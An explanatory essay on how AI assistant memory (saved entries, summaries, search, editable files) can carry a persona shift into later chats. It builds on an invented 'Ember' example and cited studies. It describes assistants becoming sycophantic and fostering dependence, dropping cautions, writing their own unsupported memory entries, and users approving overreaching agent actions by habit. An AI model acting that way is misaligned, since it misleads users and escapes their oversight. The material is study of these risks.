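# How the design of AI assistant memory carries persona shifts into later conversations

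## What assistant memory is and how a persona shift gets into it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that read text and continue it. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use does not change them. Everything specific to a conversation reaches the model through its context window, the text the product sends it before each reply. That text normally includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. When the user opens a new conversation, the product starts a new context window, and the model has no access to the old one.

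Assistant memory gets around this. It is text that a product keeps from earlier conversations and gives to the model in later ones, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude without the feature as a "stateless chat interface". Because the memory is only text, users can even copy and paste it from one company's model to another's, though the models' weights may be quite different. Google's *Make the switch* has the user paste a suggested prompt into the old assistant, copy the summary of preferences it returns, and paste that into Gemini, which saves the details for the next chat. Anthropic offers a similar import for Claude.

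Companies may also train future models on users' chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* mentions this for personal accounts with a particular setting switched on. This training changes the model's weights and is separate from memory.

### Persona shift and carryover

Most of what memory carries is mundane, such as a deadline, a diet or a manager's name. But some of the conversations it draws on are strange, and an assistant's manner can change considerably over a long conversation. A persona shift is a change, during a conversation, in the character, values or self-image that an assistant displays. This definition covers only what the assistant writes, not whether the model has a self-image in any deeper sense.

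Carryover is the part of a persona shift that appears in a later conversation because of memory. If a user begins the next day by calling the assistant by yesterday's pet name and coaxing back yesterday's tone, some of the old character will probably return. That part is not carryover, because it would have returned even with memory switched off.

In an invented example, a user talks to a general assistant for sixty turns one evening about a job they have come to dislike. At first the assistant asks what has changed at work, notes that it is hearing one side of a dispute, and brings up savings when the user first mentions resigning. The user wants more warmth, and the assistant becomes warmer. Partway through, the user proposes the name Ember, and the assistant adopts it. By the sixtieth turn the assistant is writing as Ember, a confidant who tells the user that nobody else understands them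 so well, and it no longer brings up savings or the other side of the dispute. The next day the user opens a new conversation and asks whether to accept a job offer.

Three candidate memory entries come out of that evening, a memory entry being one stored item, usually a sentence or short note, that someone can add, change or delete by itself:

- The user may leave their job.
- The user likes warm, informal replies.
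- The assistant is Ember, who understands the user best.

The first is a fact about the user, and the second is a preference about manner. The third is partly self-description (stored text about what the assistant is, feels, values or is called) and partly relationship framing (stored text about what the assistant and the user are to each other). All three are fair notes on the evening, since Ember did say those things. But the third turns a line from the conversation into a standing statement, and nothing in the sixty turns of chat gave grounds for believing it.

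A persona shift accumulates over many turns, partly through the assistant's own replies, without anyone deciding on it or putting it into words. This differs from a preference that the user states on purpose. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples of such preferences: always give vegetarian recipes, remember that the user has no car, do not forget that the user teaches English. In each example, the user decides what future conversations should take into account and says so.

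The line gets harder to draw when the user asks for a persona outright. "Call yourself Ember and talk to me like a friend" is a stated preference, and a product that honours it next week is doing its job. The user in the example did ask for the name and the warmth. They never asked for the cautions to stop, and never asked to hear that no one else understood them. So it seems better to sort the evening's changes one at a time than to classify Ember as a whole. (Had the user explicitly asked for the cautions to stop, that too would be a stated preference. Whether an assistant should comply is then a question about what users may ask for, and it would arise in a product with no memory at all.)

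Stored text often doesn't show whether the user stated a preference or a model inferred it. OpenAI separates custom instructions, which it defines as direct guidance from the user, from memory, which can use information that develops across conversations. But within memory, an entry about warm replies reads the same whether the user requested warmth or a model guessed at it from the transcript. Some products advertise such guesses. According to Google's *Configure personalization and memory*, Gemini Enterprise, the version for companies, "infers stylistic preferences" from recent conversations. An assistant that drifted into intimacy could therefore store a note that the user prefers it.

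### The five stages

Between the evening with Ember and the question about the job offer, text passes through five stages.

**Writing** produces the text that is stored. The user can dictate an entry, the model can compose one during the conversation, or a background process can write one from the transcript afterwards. This stage may reduce sixty turns to a sentence, so it determines what is kept from the evening and whose wording is used. A model that writes the entry during the conversation has Ember's replies in its context window.

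**Storing** keeps the text as a list of entries, a running summary, a set of files, or the old transcript itself. The form limits what anyone can do with the text later. If the Ember entry is one line on a list, a user can delete it. In a paragraph that also covers the user's job, family and taste in prose, the same idea may be spread over several clauses, which makes it harder to remove.

**Selecting** means choosing which stored text a new conversation gets. Some products supply certain text every time and look up the rest when it appears relevant. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that is likely to improve the answer. Google's *Personal Intelligence*, named after the feature that personalises Gemini, similarly says that the system analyses the prompt and determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help. For the question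 about a job offer, the first entry is an obvious match. The other two have nothing to do with jobs, though a system could reasonably treat a note on tone as relevant to every reply.

**Inserting** puts the selected text into the context window, where the model reads it together with the developer's instructions and the user's message. Inserted text is hard to remove within a conversation. Google lets users switch personalisation off partway through a Gemini chat, but warns that earlier parts of the chat remain available as context. If Ember's voice has already influenced the first answer about the job offer, that answer stays in the window after the user switches personalisation off.

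**Revising** updates, merges or drops stored text. OpenAI invested in it to keep memories current. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that its earlier saved memories went out of date, depended on users to maintain them, and could contradict one another. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is wrong once that Saturday has passed.

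This kind of revision would affect the three entries differently, and the Ember entry could well outlast the other two. The entry about leaving the old job is out of date once the user takes the new one. The Ember entry has no date, and no event in the user's life makes it false. A check for contradictions would catch it only if some other stored text described the assistant differently, and memories mostly describe users.

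### How the main products do it in late 2026

The three largest assistants combine four designs, in different proportions.

The oldest kind is the list of saved entries. In ChatGPT, these are details that the user asks the assistant to remember or that the assistant saves as useful context. ChatGPT stores them separately from the chats they came from. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends them for anything the user wants ChatGPT always to keep in mind. OpenAI now treats the list as a legacy option, which some users can switch back to. Gemini's counterpart is the instructions that a user saves on purpose. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says these stay until the user deletes them.

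Summaries built from chat history have largely taken over in ChatGPT. A memory summary is a running text that a model condenses from many conversations and rewrites from time to time. OpenAI calls the background process "dreaming". By its account, ChatGPT had only saved memories in 2024, added a first version of dreaming in 2025, and had a third version in 2026. OpenAI says the earlier versions supplemented the saved list and were not good enough to serve as a whole memory system, whereas the new architecture is built on dreaming. It reached paying users in the United States first, in June 2026, with free users to follow in the weeks after (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI cautions that this high-level view may leave out details that memory can still draw on. A user who finds no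 mention of Ember there therefore cannot conclude that Ember is absent from memory.

Gemini also uses past chats to generate what Google calls "personalized insights". By June 2026, Gemini Live could use them in spoken conversations too, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026). In November 2026, Google began to roll out its own readable summary. It sorts personal details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and includes a history of changes, according to Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026). Google says the feature is limited to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad.

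Claude's legacy memory system, which some organisations still use, also relies on a summary. It condenses the chat history every 24 hours and adds the result to the context of every new conversation outside a project. Under that design, the model would receive the whole summary with the job-offer question, including anything about Ember, without the system checking whether it was relevant to jobs.

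A third design searches old conversations when they are needed. On Claude's paid plans, the user can ask what an earlier chat covered, and the model searches past chats and works from the results. This technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up stored text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a visible step in which the model uses an outside function. If the system puts the original passages into the new conversation, which is called verbatim retrieval, Ember can return in its original words. ChatGPT also draws on past chats and can list one among the sources beneath a response.

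The newest design gives the model files to edit. Claude's current memory consists of short files, one per topic, and the model adds to them during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The next conversation has the new date, though the user never asked Claude to remember it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a job in many steps.) What the user says in chat can therefore shape a report that the agent drafts, and material from the task can come back into chat. Google's agent, Gemini Spark, saves text files related to its tasks on a remote computer, and those files can include personal information that it used along the way. For Ember, the immediate saving matters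 more than the sharing, because a sentence that the model writes at turn fifty-five is ready for the next conversation. With a daily summary, the memory is written some hours later, in a separate pass over the text.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all describe the contents of memory as information about the user. Anthropic lists the user's role and projects, the people and places in their life, and their communication preferences and working style. Google's five headings cover similar information. OpenAI's three objectives for good memory are to carry useful context forward, to follow preferences and constraints, and to stay current. None concerns whether the assistant keeps its own character. The published exclusions mostly protect privacy or enforce usage rules. By default, Claude's memory leaves out topics such as health, religion and politics, and it never stores government ID numbers.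 Google does not save information when its systems detect a possible breach of its terms.

That leaves no obvious place for a sentence about what the assistant is, but I doubt this does much to protect users against the third entry.

A model that writes only about the user can still record that the user feels close to Ember or prefers to hear from Ember when making big decisions. Either line would fit under relationships or communication preferences and would bring the persona into the next prompt.

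### The chain for one entry

For a single entry and a single later conversation, the stages combine into a product:

chance of carryover = chance the product writes the entry × chance the entry survives revision × chance the product selects it × chance it changes behaviour once in the prompt

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so multiplying them doesn't require the stages to be independent. The second factor, for instance, is the chance that the entry survives revision given that the product wrote it. Storing and inserting have no factors of their own, on the assumption that products rarely lose stored text and always put the entries they select into the prompt. "Changes behaviour" here means that the entry brings back some part of the persona shift. It doesn't include ordinary uses of memory, such as answering differently after learning the user's plans.

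By this estimate, the first entry, that the user may leave their job, has high values for writing and selection and a low value for the final step. It gives the assistant useful context for the job offer and doesn't mention Ember. It might still carry some of Ember's influence. If Ember's encouragement produced much of the wish to leave, the entry records that wish as the user's own, and the next day's assistant can't tell that Ember encouraged it.

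The entry about warm replies probably scores well on the first three factors, since it is harmless to write, slow to go out of date and arguably relevant to everything. The last factor is uncertain because, although the user asked for warmth, that request might also bring back some of the assistant's earlier lack of caution about resigning and savings.

The last of the three factors is likely to be the largest for the Ember entry, because the entry explicitly describes the model's identity and its relationship to the user. An assistant that follows it might skip comparing salaries and notice periods and tell the user that it already knows what they need. The other two factors depend heavily on the product's design. A product that selects memories by topic may leave the entry out of a conversation about a job offer, while one that supplies its whole summary every time will include it.

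Designs also differ in which step of the chain is most likely to stop a persona shift. With search over old chats, the first two factors are close to one, because the product keeps the transcript unless the user chose an incognito chat, and it does not rewrite what it keeps. Whether the shift carries over then depends almost entirely on selection. With an explicit saved entry, survival is close to one until somebody deletes it. OpenAI contrasts this with information derived from chat history, which can change as the system updates what it treats as worth remembering. When a summary is rewritten several times before the next conversation, each rewrite can drop the Ember line or state it more firmly.

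A low value at any stage of the chain keeps the whole product low, so a designer can choose where to intervene, but the choice affects what else the user loses. A memory system that selects less of everything will bring back Ember less often, but it will also forget more often that the user was thinking of leaving their job, the one detail from that evening that would really help the next day's assistant. A rule against writing self-descriptions to memory would keep the entry about the job, but it wouldn't stop Ember from returning through a transcript that search can reach.

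The formula leaves out two effects. First, a note on warmth and a note on Ember in the same prompt may have more effect together than either would alone, so calculating each separately could understate the total. Second, a persona shift can reinforce itself through memory. If Ember appears in the conversation about the job offer, that conversation becomes new material for memory, and a model deciding what to record now has two days of Ember to draw from.

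## Why a stored note can change the assistant's character

An entry in the prompt can change the model's behaviour even though its weights are the same as before the evening with Ember. Continuing a text involves inferring what sort of speaker is writing it, and a sentence about Ember is evidence about that speaker.

### Inferring the speaker

Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of human writing, which teaches it to write as almost any character. In post-training, they train it to write as one character, the helpful assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an argument that this character stays underspecified and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. If so, text in the prompt can fill some of the gaps too.

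*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats this kind of inference as Bayesian. The model has degrees of belief in hidden concepts, and the text it reads updates them. Applied to Ember, the rule would be:

odds of Ember after reading = odds of Ember before reading × (probability of the text if Ember is speaking ÷ probability of the text if the usual assistant is speaking)

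Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of Ember start at 1 to 1,000 and that Ember is three times as likely as the usual assistant to write each Ember-like line. The probability of Ember is then about 7% after four such lines, 42% after six and 87% after eight. In the paper's experiments, behaviour followed a similar S-shaped curve as the number of examples in the prompt rose, changing suddenly after a long stretch of little effect. Those examples were not memory entries, so applying the result to memory is an inference. If it holds, it would explain how two notes together could change the assistant's character when neither would alone.

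A model can also adopt a way of responding without concluding anything about its identity, by continuing the pattern in its context window. If the window contains warm replies that never mention savings, the next reply is likely to be warm and leave out savings too. The model can imitate old dialogue retrieved from memory in the same way. A one-line note contains little to imitate, so its effect depends more on what the model infers from it.

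### How far context moves a model

Several experiments have measured how text in the context window affects a model's views and manner. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then repeated the question. In some tasks, another model debated with them or tried to persuade them about moral dilemmas and safety requests that one model would accept and another would refuse. In others, the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did research on the web, without anyone trying to persuade them.

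The study measured stated belief and behaviour separately. Stated belief is the side a model picks when asked, and behaviour is the action it chooses in a task where the options imply a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentage that shifted, with stated belief before the slash and behaviour after it.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
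| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

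An assistant's stated beliefs and behaviour can change by different amounts. In debate, GPT-5's stated beliefs changed more than its behaviour, while the opposite was true of Claude 4 Sonnet. An assistant might therefore deny being Ember and still leave out the savings, or answer to the name and give balanced advice. Under persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer.

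Geng and colleagues also tried to find out which sentences caused the shift after reading by masking the passages closest in meaning to the survey questions. With conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted on 90% of the questions both before masking and after the 200 most relevant sentences were masked. The check covered only a few texts and ten questions, but it suggests that the general framing of a long document can matter more than its explicit claims. If the same is true of stored memory, it would be harder to remove an influence by deleting the sentence that states it.

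All of this happened within one context, and the second measurement came straight after the task. Geng and colleagues list whether the shifts last as an open question. The shifts were also in opinions on morality and politics, which are only part of an assistant's character.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked at manner instead, using newer models and real work. They took long coding sessions that developers had donated, copied the context at various points, and added an unrelated question to each copy, such as what the assistant's favourite programming language was. A fresh assistant often says it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it may answer Python. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the standard assistant manner, and the researchers compared these scores with scores for replies given after meaningless filler of the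 same length. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler.

That is fairly broad evidence that context alters the assistant's manner, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, judges from five model families disagreed even on whether the average shift was positive or negative. The models answered direct questions about their identity almost as usual, and text from someone else's session shifted them about as much as the session's own history did. The effect also varied widely between models. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. A reminder of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words) restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured. Long working sessions therefore seem to loosen the assistant's manner without giving it a new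 identity, though they barely affect some current models.

Coding tools periodically compact a session, replacing earlier turns with a summary. Ding and colleagues compared the persona shift before and after 169 compactions and found an average change of only 0.03 points, so compaction did not reliably clear the shift. However, these sessions had not ended, and a new conversation the next day would begin with much less of the old context.

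### Character as a direction inside the model

Other researchers have looked for character in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of responses, and the method can start from a plain-language description of the trait. Researchers can measure a model's position along the vector to monitor the trait, or push the activations along it to strengthen or weaken the trait.

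Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the idea to whole characters. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The Assistant Axis is then:

axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the roles

A model's projection onto this axis indicates how close it is to its usual character at that moment. The team tracked the projection in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. Coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them well away from it. The evening with Ember is closer to therapy than to coding because the talk was of unhappiness and being understood. In one transcript that closely resembles it, Qwen 3 32B promised a user who was withdrawing from other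 people that it would always be there, and did not encourage them to talk to anyone else.

The position on the axis also appears to affect conduct. Lu and colleagues replayed such conversations with the same user messages while holding the activations within the assistant's normal range:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the lowest value allowed. The formula raises any projection below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. With this cap, Qwen still offered comfort but steered the user towards other people. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't a choice about memory. The result matters for memory because conversation alone had moved the projection, which influences the model's conduct.

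Two later papers support the link between these directions and behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activation along a persona vector rises as the character shows more strongly in the output, though fine-tuning had changed the weights of the models it tested. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), ready-made role vectors reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose. This suggests that the character a model is playing is connected to how readily it agrees, as it was in Ember.

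Some findings in *The Assistant Axis* are evidence against lasting carryover. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. In another case, Qwen began in the role of a broker in insider information, and a series of practical how-to questions moved it back toward the assistant persona far enough that it refused a harmful request about half the time.

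A question about a job offer is practical, so it should pull the model back towards its assistant character. A note about Ember in the prompt could counter that pull on every turn, but the experiment didn't test this because its conversations had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the chat). The models were also smaller than those in the main products and did no separate reasoning before answering.

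### When the note describes only the user

Memory mostly describes users, and these descriptions alone can change how an assistant behaves. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, about 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the poster had done anything wrong.

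The models answered with no context, with a student's real chats, with a memory profile condensed from those chats, or with unrelated synthetic chats of similar length. The profiles had the largest effect on three of the models, raising the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full chats raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points.

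The other two models did not follow this pattern. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more sycophantic with the real chats but did not change significantly with the profiles. Its sycophancy also rose by 15 points with synthetic chats unrelated to the user, so part of the change came from having any long context. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either the real chats or the profiles.

The increase is not carryover, even though an adviser who stops mentioning the other side of a dispute sounds a lot like Ember. These students hadn't drawn the chatbot into a new character, and their profiles described the students, not the assistant. A test of carryover would have to subtract the increase, because an ordinary profile might make the job-offer answer less cautious even if the evening with Ember had never happened. *PersistBench* (2026) and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) both treat this effect as a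 failure in its own right and call it memory-induced sycophancy.

Newer work finds effects from much shorter notes. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, put brief statements about the user, such as age or occupation, before questions to which they were irrelevant. These statements changed the written reasoning of four models more than meaningless filler did, and the effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about twice that in DeepSeek-R1. The final answers often still looked sensible. Each test was a single question, though, and the notes again described the user.

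A stored fact does not always have its intended effect. *ProTTT* (2026), which tests ways of adapting models to users, found that stating information about the user in the prompt does not necessarily improve personalisation, so some stored entries probably have no effect, good or bad.

### Where the note sits and how the prompt labels it

Jain and colleagues gave the models the profiles along with an instruction to personalise, and they suspect that such instructions influenced the answers more than the user's context did. They couldn't test commercial memory, because companies don't offer it through the interfaces researchers use. The wording of these instructions varies considerably across research prompts. In *Tailored to you* (2026), the system prompt includes a summary of past conversations and tells the model to tailor its replies to that summary without mentioning that it has one.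 *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has a moderate instruction that warns against forcing in unrelated memories, and an aggressive one that tells the model to at least match its tone to the user's known style if no memory applies. Under the aggressive instruction, the entry about warm replies would shape the job-offer answer too.

A note's placement in the prompt may matter as well as its wording. Chat software marks each part of a prompt as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, and system text is meant to take precedence over the user's. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models from 2024 which demographic group the user belonged to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They asked each model to describe 50 groups and measured how much the negativity of each description varied with the user's group. For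 five of the six models, it varied more when the user's group was given in the system prompt. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost zero for GPT-4o mini.

The wording changed along with the position. The system version included an instruction to stay true to the nature of the user's identity, while the user version only stated the identity. The extra instruction could account for some or all of the difference. In some replies, mostly from the smaller models, the model also treated the note about the user as a description of itself, for example by speaking as someone who lives with a chronic condition.

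The closest test of placement for an assistant's own identity began with a malfunction in February 2026, when a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting as if Paul were somebody else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the fault to the software around the model, which put Paul's persona into the system prompt only when a session started. On later turns, the model still received the whole conversation, but the system prompt no longer included the persona.

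In the experiment that followed, none of 20 sessions failed when the system prompt contained the persona on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it contained the persona only on the first turn. Those failures came after one or more "heartbeats", which are automatic messages that prompt the agent to check for tasks. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as a third party, did not recognise the channel it was using, or sent the user a stock reply meant for the heartbeat. Putting the persona back in the system prompt prevented the failure in all ten sessions.

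Conversation history alone could sometimes maintain the persona. When a conversation with a person, full of references to Paul's character, replaced the heartbeats, the Paul persona persisted in all 20 sessions, even without the persona in the system prompt. Fraile Navarro notes that this conversation differed from the heartbeats in both content and sender, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

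Ordinary conversation could also hide the change. Among 18 agents that had gone back to chatting normally after a failure, only one still spoke as Paul when asked who was there, while all 17 agents in the comparison group did.

This suggests that a self-description would influence Ember more strongly if it appeared in the system prompt on every turn than if it stayed in the conversation history. The evidence covers only one model family, and an operator deliberately wrote Paul's persona at length, so a one-line memory entry would probably have a weaker effect. A persona in the system prompt can also fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because they pay less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grows.

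The same words could therefore affect a model differently depending on how they are presented to it. "You are Ember, who understands the user best" is an instruction when it appears in the system prompt. A dated quotation such as "On Tuesday the assistant called itself Ember" is a record, and a model can use it without becoming Ember. If a search tool returns the sentence, it is labeled as information the model looked up, which should give it less authority, but this is an inference from how developers intend these labels to work. None of the experiments above delivered an assistant's self-description as a tool result or compared all three forms using the same wording.

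The label may not be reliable. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that separating system text from user text does not reliably determine which instruction a model follows, even in simple conflicts over formatting. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can judge where a passage came from by its style and content as well as by its markers. A model might therefore give some of a system prompt's authority to a search result written in the second person, in the style of a system prompt. Rewriting the Ember entry as a dated, third-person report would remove that cue while still letting the next day's assistant know what the user had called it.

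## Deciding who writes a memory: the model, the user or both

The Ember entry could read as an instruction or as a dated report, depending on who writes it, and with some choices of writer it would not exist. A write policy is the rule for what enters memory and who must agree to it. Current products use four main policies, and several mix them.

### Four write policies

The model can save what it judges useful without telling the user, who finds out by opening the settings or noticing the effect in a later conversation. Claude's memory works roughly this way for everyday topics, since the notices Anthropic describes cover only sensitive ones such as health. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT's background process also saves memories without waiting for a request. With this design, only the model or a developer's filter could have kept the new self-image out of memory on the evening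 with Ember. The model can draw on the full conversation when deciding what to save, but it makes that decision while still in the Ember persona.

Under a write-and-notify policy, the assistant saves an entry and then immediately tells the user. According to OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does this whenever it saves or updates a saved memory. The user can now delete the Ember entry, but if they are absorbed in the conversation and ignore the notice, the entry stays. Anthropic is stricter about sensitive topics. Once a user has opted in, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something on such a topic, and if the user declines, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. Older versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, so Claude doesn't save those topics there.

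A propose-and-approve policy reverses the default, because a proposal that the user ignores is not saved. The coding tool Cursor introduced approvals for memories generated by a background process "to preserve trust", according to Cursor's *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab*. Users could also edit the wording before the model used it. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also asks permission to store an entry. Since May 2026, its prompt has shown users whether the entry will be a private preference or a fact that everyone working on the project can see, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026). Under this policy, the user can read the proposed Ember entry and reject it before it has any effect.

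The remaining policy lets only the user write. ChatGPT's custom instructions work this way. Cursor may have moved towards this policy too. In the forum thread *Are my memories gone?*, its staff said that the company had removed the memory feature and that users could export their entries into rules they maintain themselves. In another thread, *Memory tool dissapeared*, a staff member said that Cursor had removed only the management screen. Under this policy the user has complete control but gets no suggestions about what to save from a conversation.

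However, a user can decide to save a memory without writing it. Users can have Gemini remember details by talking to it (Google, 2026), and Claude accepts "remember this". If the user says "remember what we are to each other" at turn sixty, Ember chooses the words that are stored. The policy keeps Ember's wording out of memory only when the user types the stored text.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 users

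*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what a model saves on its own. The team used Prolific, a site for finding research participants, to recruit 80 regular ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The users requested their histories under the GDPR, the European Union law that entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and donated them to the study. The files record each use of the tool that stores memories, so the researchers could match 2,050 entries, from 65 of the users, with the messages that prompted them.

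Only 84 of these entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96% on its own. The team searched for particular words, so it would have missed requests phrased differently, but Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found a similar pattern in a larger sample, with signs of an explicit request in 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 users. A language model labelled those memories, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass.

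These figures also suggest that if users had to ask for every entry, most of what ChatGPT now remembers would be missing, although people would presumably ask more often if they knew that nothing was saved automatically. OpenAI compares its early saved memories, which depended on strong cues from the user, to someone who takes a few notes and forgets the rest.

In Garimella's sample, about 65% of memory entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the entries in theirs, mostly wishes and goals. One entry recorded that the user felt lonely at times and wanted more companionship, and another that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because money was short and doctors were hard to reach. The second entry is relationship framing, even though the sentence is about the user. Neither study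 counted entries about the assistant itself, so there is no estimate of how often a line like Ember's gets into memory.

The entries were mostly faithful to what users had written. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared somewhere in the user's messages or earlier memories, and 47% appeared in the message that triggered it. Word overlap is a weak test, because an entry can rearrange someone's words into something they never meant, and an entry that repeats an earlier mistaken memory will score well. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate whether each entry followed from the user's history. It judged 77% to be stated or paraphrased, 14% to be logical inferences, 5% weakly supported and 4% unsupported. Some entries received low ratings because their information came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see.

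All these comparisons used only the user's side of the conversation. In one case, a user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to something more interesting, and the resulting entry said the person was creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user had not mentioned that job in the message, so ChatGPT had presumably saved its own invention. The Ember entry could come about in the same way, since the user proposed the name but the assistant added the claim that it understood the user best.

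### When the shifted model is the author

During a persona shift, the shifted model decides what to save. The usual assistant might note how much the user has in savings, or that it has heard only one side of the dispute at work. Ember, the shifted persona, no longer mentions either and is more likely to record the closeness of that evening's conversation.

In *MicroVerse* (2026), simulated agents write their own memories and score each from 1 to 10 for importance. When the scores of new memories add up to a set threshold, the agent reviews selected high-scoring ones and decides whether to revise its profile of itself. If an agent's persona has shifted and it gives high scores to memories that fit the new persona, it would reach the threshold sooner and then review mostly evidence in favour of the change.

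The wording of a memory causes problems even when the choice of facts is fair. "The user is finally ready to leave a job that never deserved them" contains much the same fact as "The user may leave their job", but adds Ember's opinion.

A small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) supports the worry that memory preserves a change in manner. The author gave gpt-4.1-mini a self-description that stressed careful reasoning and attention to uncertainty, then replaced it with one that stressed decisive answers and few caveats. The agent built up memory under the new description. When the author restored the original description but kept the memory, the agent's decisiveness remained elevated, and its replies fitted the restored description poorly. Ember's case is similar, since it too had dropped its cautions. The size of the effect is harder to interpret without a comparison with memory built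 up under the original description, which would show how much comes from the shifted text and how much from having any memory in the prompt.

### Asking a user who is still talking to Ember

Requiring the user's approval gives someone other than the model a say in what is remembered. But by turn fifty-five, the model has spent much of the evening telling the user that nobody else understands them so well. Because the approval request comes in the middle of that conversation, refusing may feel like slighting a friend.

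For some people, accepting the entry would be a considered preference. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, includes a role-player who has been attached to one original character for six to seven years. A companion product that did not store that character would fail this user. But a click on "approve" looks the same from this user as from someone who will regret the entry by morning.

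### Approval by habit

Users may also approve a memory without reading it. The closest measurements come from coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users approve without reading. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The real rate may be higher, because the testers had no project of their own at risk and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check.

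*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found more resistance, but participants who decided case by case still approved 40% of the overreaching actions that the prompts showed them.

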